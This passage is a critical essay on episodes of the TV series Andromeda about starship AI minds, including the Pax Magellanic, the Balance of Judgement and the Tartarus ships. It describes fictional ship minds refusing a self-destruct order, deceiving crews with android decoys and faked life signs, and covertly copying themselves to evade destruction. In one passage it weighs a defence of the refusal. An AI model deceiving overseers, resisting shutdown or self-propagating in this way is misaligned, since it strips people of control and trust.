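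Any ships that did join may later have been destroyed. According to DVD Talk, the third season ends with Nietzscheans and other forces destroying the Commonwealth fleet and, for a while, apparently the restored Commonwealth itself. That account does not place the Tartarus ships in the battle, but they would have been an obvious part of it, since Hunt wanted them as the core of the new High Guard.

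### Reception and the timing of the eraser

The episode received little critical attention. DVD Talk's review recommends the second season but warns that its stories are "nothing you should think too hard about", and it summarises this one without judging it. The most useful response is a viewer's review on IMDb, which calls the episode solid and praises it for raising philosophical issues about the rights of artificial intelligence. The reviewer came to like Michael Hurst's Ryan after some doubts and found the fiftieth-world subplot unnecessary but funny. They were also pleased that the episode didn't end as they expected. They don't say what ending they had in mind, though Ryan becoming captain of another ship would surprise most people.

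Their main complaint is that the Nietzscheans, after three hundred years, work out how to delete ship minds on the very day Hunt attempts his rescue. They forgive this as dramatic licence.

The eraser is a sound idea, because it explains why the Drago-Kazov kept ships they couldn't use and gives the prisoners a reason to leave after so long. Its timing weakens the story, though, because it gives the ships an urgent reason to leave that has nothing to do with captains. A ship could think Hunt entirely wrong about command and still follow the Maru out. If the eraser had been a year from completion, Hunt would have had to win the argument or go home without a fleet.

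The plot could still have returned to the dispute once everyone was safe and the ships could refuse Hunt without dying for it. Ryan's captaincy partly does this, but he is the one ship mind who had already left Tartarus, and his appointment does not settle what Hunt owes to those who had stayed.

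## Two warships that survived alone

Before Hunt reached Tartarus, where the ships had each other for company, he met two other High Guard warships that had survived alone for three centuries. Both had gone mad by then, so he had some reason to doubt that a ship mind could manage without a captain.

### The Pax Magellanic

The first is the Pax Magellanic, in "The Mathematics of Tears" (January 2001). Miller and Stentz devised the story, and Matt Kiene and Joe Reinkemeyer wrote the script. The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki's *The Mathematics of Tears* has the fullest account of the plot. A list of derelict High Guard ships leads Hunt to the Herodotus system, where a golden ghost ship is rumoured to attack passing vessels. He finds an asteroid field where a planet should be, and a transmission repeating "No tears". It comes from a gold-coloured cruiser of Andromeda's class, whom Rommie recognises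 as an older sister. Her nickname was Maggie, and according to the same wiki's *Pax Magellanic*, the other ship minds considered her the eldest of the class.

The ship's internal defences attack Hunt's party until the crew shut them off. Lieutenant Jill Pearce is in command, and neither she nor her crew have aged since the fall. She says this is because a Nietzschean weapon destroyed the planet. Captain Warrick is dead and the slipstream drive doesn't work. Without it the nearest system is four centuries away, and Pearce says they might have died before they got there. This is a weak excuse, because they don't age and would have been three quarters of the way there when Hunt arrived if they had set out at once.

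Tyr is the first to doubt Pearce's story. He says that Nietzscheans do not destroy habitable planets, especially when they are on them, and that the debris shows no trace of the only Nietzschean weapon that could do it. Rommie then enters the ship's virtual reality to meet the ship mind directly and gathers that Pearce destroyed the planet. Pearce changes her account, now saying that Warrick ordered her to bombard his own position to prevent his capture, and that this must have set off a chain reaction. Meanwhile, Harper and the ship's engineer, Dutch, get through a welded door and find that somebody deliberately ejected a component called the exotic matter pulsar, and Dutch tries to throw Harper over a railing.

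Harper exposes the crew as androids by tricking the ship into running a diagnostic on them. Every member of the crew stops and slumps, including Pearce, the ship's avatar. The ship mind had changed her avatar's appearance and her nickname, which would explain why Rommie didn't recognise her sister. She had also faked the crew's life signs, and had built the androids from the dead crew's medical records because she was lonely. Epsicokhan notes that Dutch had supposedly spent a century trying to repair the slipstream drive before giving up. If the ship mind controlled him throughout, she knew why he couldn't fix it.

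### Warrick's order

Her memories show that she and Warrick were lovers, which High Guard rules forbade. During the Nietzschean revolt, he took his entire crew down to the planet to help a Commonwealth general and left her alone in orbit. When the Nietzscheans overwhelmed them, he ordered her to destroy herself so that the enemy could not capture her and get into her computers. She tried to persuade him to escape, then refused the order and ejected the pulsar, which destroyed the planet and everyone on it.

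Epsicokhan thinks she killed her captain and crew instead of herself. In the wiki's account, she insists the planet's destruction was not her fault, because her lover had betrayed her. That defence makes more sense if she meant to destroy the planet, since a betrayal might excuse a killing but would be irrelevant to an accident.

Unlike Ryan's captain, Warrick stayed loyal to the Commonwealth, and his order had a sound military purpose because ship minds hold classified material. Real navies destroy their own ships for similar reasons, as Captain Hans Langsdorff did when he blew up the German warship Admiral Graf Spee off Montevideo in 1939. Langsdorff took his crew off first, and Warrick's crew had also left, but the ship's mind had nowhere to go. Warrick was ordering someone who loved him to kill herself. Epsicokhan thinks he is partly to blame for what she did, because he should never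 have become intimate with her.

Hunt is less forgiving. He tells her that she disobeyed a direct order and betrayed an oath that could require her to sacrifice herself. She replies that the Commonwealth is dead and there was no point in obeying. But when Warrick gave the order, the Commonwealth's forces were still fighting. A better defence would be that no officer can order a person to die merely to keep secrets from an enemy, though even that would justify only her refusal, not the destruction of a planet.

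Hunt was also willing to erase her. He first raised the possibility while she still seemed to be a damaged ship in need of repair, though he assured Rommie it wouldn't come to that. After the androids turned violent, he and Tyr both advised it, and Rommie had to insist on confronting her sister first. At Tartarus, Hunt would rescue ship minds from the Drago-Kazov, who wanted to erase them. The Pax Magellanic was dangerous, while the Drago-Kazov simply wanted the hulls, but that difference might not have reassured a captive ship who knew of the earlier case.

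The androids attack the Maru to music from Wagner's *The Flying Dutchman*, an opera about a captain cursed to sail until a faithful woman releases him. Hunt's party gets away, and the Pax Magellanic opens fire on Andromeda. Andromeda shoots back, intending only to disable her, but the Pax Magellanic lowers her own defences so that the shots kill her. In her last words, she says this will end a nightmare of centuries. She carries out Warrick's order three hundred years late, though apparently to end her own pain rather than out of duty.

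Afterwards Rommie asks Rev Bem, a Magog monk in Hunt's crew, whether artificial minds have souls. He says anything that can love has one. When she says love can make someone crazy, he tells her that this is what tears are for.

Epsicokhan gave the episode three stars out of four. He loved the fight set to Wagner but found the storytelling choppy, and he noticed that the androids begin to whirr and jerk only after the script reveals what they are. He also thought it implausible that Hunt could work out Pearce's identity by translating "Pax Magellanic" from Latin. In *Andromeda*, a review of the whole series for the technology site Slashdot, Chris DiBona singles out the episode as one that makes you want to see more.

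### The Balance of Judgement and Gabriel

Ethlie Ann Vare wrote "Star-Crossed", which aired three months later, in April 2001. Its villains are the Restors, a movement that attacks ships to end space travel, which it blames for destroying native cultures and ecosystems. According to IMDb's *Star-Crossed* page, a Restor fighter rams a freighter in the opening scene and kills all 536 people aboard. The one surviving escape pod carries an android named Gabriel, who claims to be a teacher fleeing his oppressors. Rommie falls in love with him almost at once.

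Hunt decides to attack the Restors' base, which turns out to be a High Guard warship called the Balance of Judgement, built to destroy other starships. Gabriel is her avatar. According to Jammer's Reviews, the ship has no crew, and her mind founded the Restors out of an obsolete and paranoid need to protect the Commonwealth's interests at all costs. It isn't clear why this led her to ban space travel, but she may have reasoned that enemies who couldn't travel couldn't conquer what was left of the Commonwealth. TV Tropes points out that the Restors need slipstream to find the ships they attack, and that their leader is herself a starship.

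Sluss (2001), in *Star-Crossed*, doubts that a lone artificial mind could have organised people who oppose technology. But the Pax Magellanic's androids passed for human long enough to fool Hunt, and the Balance could have used similar androids to recruit followers without telling them who was in charge. It is harder to explain how a ship with no crew travelled reliably through slipstream, unless some of those followers came aboard to pilot her.

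Rommie feels emotions more strongly than Andromeda's core mind does, and BreezeWiki notes that her individuality protects her from some of the core mind's troubles. Gabriel also has a mind of his own, but he has to do what the Balance tells him, and even he can't be sure where the Balance ends and he begins. Jammer's Reviews considers his love for Rommie genuine, and his inability to act on it the real tragedy of the episode. A ship mind had already made Gabriel a slave, which is what the prisoners at Tartarus feared becoming.

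On the Balance's orders, Gabriel infects Rommie with a virus that makes her broadcast the crew's plans. He also disables some of Andromeda's systems, which leaves her open to attack. According to the episode guide Military Gogglebox, Hunt exploits this by leaving Gabriel and Rommie alone aboard Andromeda to distract the Balance while the Maru drops missiles in the Balance's path. The missiles coast into position, and the Balance flies into them.

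As his ship, the Balance, breaks up, Gabriel is briefly free of her. But she has already copied her core personality into him, and Rommie has to destroy him to stop the Balance from starting again. According to TV Tropes, Rommie then begs Hunt to have her dismantled.

Critics liked this episode much less. Jammer's Reviews first gave it two and a half stars and later lowered the rating to two, complaining that Rommie loses all objectivity after what seems like five minutes with Gabriel. The review still found something fascinating in an artificial mind that can't overcome its directives however much it wants to. Sluss gave the episode an F+ and mocked the Balance for failing to notice a few dozen missiles.

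### The copy in Rommie

The Balance had made a second copy, inside Rommie. The copy emerges two years later in "Day of Judgement, Day of Wrath" (May 2003), which Miller and Stentz wrote. Working through Rommie, it takes over a new High Guard ship, the Resolution of Hector, and forces Harper to build an avatar called Remiel. Hunt boards the ship with the ship's own avatar, Hector. They free Rommie, but Remiel kills Hector and they can't defeat him.

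Rommie reminds the Balance what the High Guard built her for, and the Balance agrees to stop. Remiel won't surrender, and when he tries to get away, Rommie and Hunt blow him into space. The plot outline on Military Gogglebox ends with Hunt's side removing every trace of the Balance from the Resolution and from Rommie. It doesn't mention whether the Balance, who had just surrendered, consented to being erased.

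According to TV Tropes, the two Balance episodes mirror each other. In the first, the fairly reasonable avatar Gabriel can't escape a fanatical ship mind. In the second, the ship mind sees reason, but her avatar Remiel stays fanatical. It's unclear why Remiel could defy the Balance when Gabriel could not. Perhaps the Balance had less hold over an avatar that Harper had built, or perhaps she never ordered Remiel to stop.

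It is also odd that an appeal to the Balance's original purpose worked, since her obsession with protecting the Commonwealth had led her to found the Restors. But the Commonwealth had been gone for centuries when she founded them. By the third episode Hunt had restored it, so she had something to protect again. The outline doesn't record whether Rommie used this argument.

### Whether ship minds need captains

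The main source for the claim that isolated ship minds go insane is TV Tropes, which reports that the series says so explicitly but doesn't quote the line or name the episode. The closest dialogue that a critic describes is in "Star-Crossed", where, according to Jammer's Reviews, Hunt explains that a starship's crew guides her mind. This is a weaker claim, because a mind without guidance can make bad decisions without being insane. Hunt also isn't a neutral witness, because he is a captain explaining why ships need people like him.

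The Pax Magellanic is poor evidence that ship minds need captains. She had a captain when she destroyed the planet, and she had been alone only since he took the crew down to fight. His affair with her and his order to die explain her actions better than solitude does. The centuries that followed probably made her worse. She gave herself a crew, but if she controlled all of them, none could tell her anything she didn't already think.

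The Balance fits the claim better, although it's unclear from the accounts when she lost her crew or whether she was sane at the time. She had plenty of followers, but apparently nobody who could overrule her. Human leaders can also go badly wrong when nobody can overrule them. She finally changed her mind because another ship mind argued with her, which suggests that she needed someone to contradict her more than she needed a captain.

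Andromeda also seems to have needed company, and not only during her months alone in slipstream. The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki's *The Warmth of an Invisible Light* mentions that Hunt once linked her mind with the Pax Magellanic's to give her company when she was off duty. He must have done this before the fall, when she had thousands of people aboard, so he evidently thought she needed more company than they provided.

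A rival explanation is that the High Guard gave its warships too much feeling. "Star-Crossed" opens with a quotation defending the practice on the grounds that a ship capable of emotion is capable of loyalty. Jammer's Reviews disputes this, since loyalty hasn't stopped people from hijacking Andromeda several times. Sluss compares ship minds to the holodecks in *Star Trek*, simulation rooms that keep endangering the crew but remain in use. Love and loyalty contributed to both disasters. A captain would not necessarily have helped in either case, and the Pax Magellanic's captain was the person she loved.

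The two mad ships are also a biased sample. Hunt heard of the Pax Magellanic through rumours that she attacked people, and he went after the Balance because her followers attacked people. He would have had much less reason to look for a ship mind who had spent three centuries quietly in orbit.
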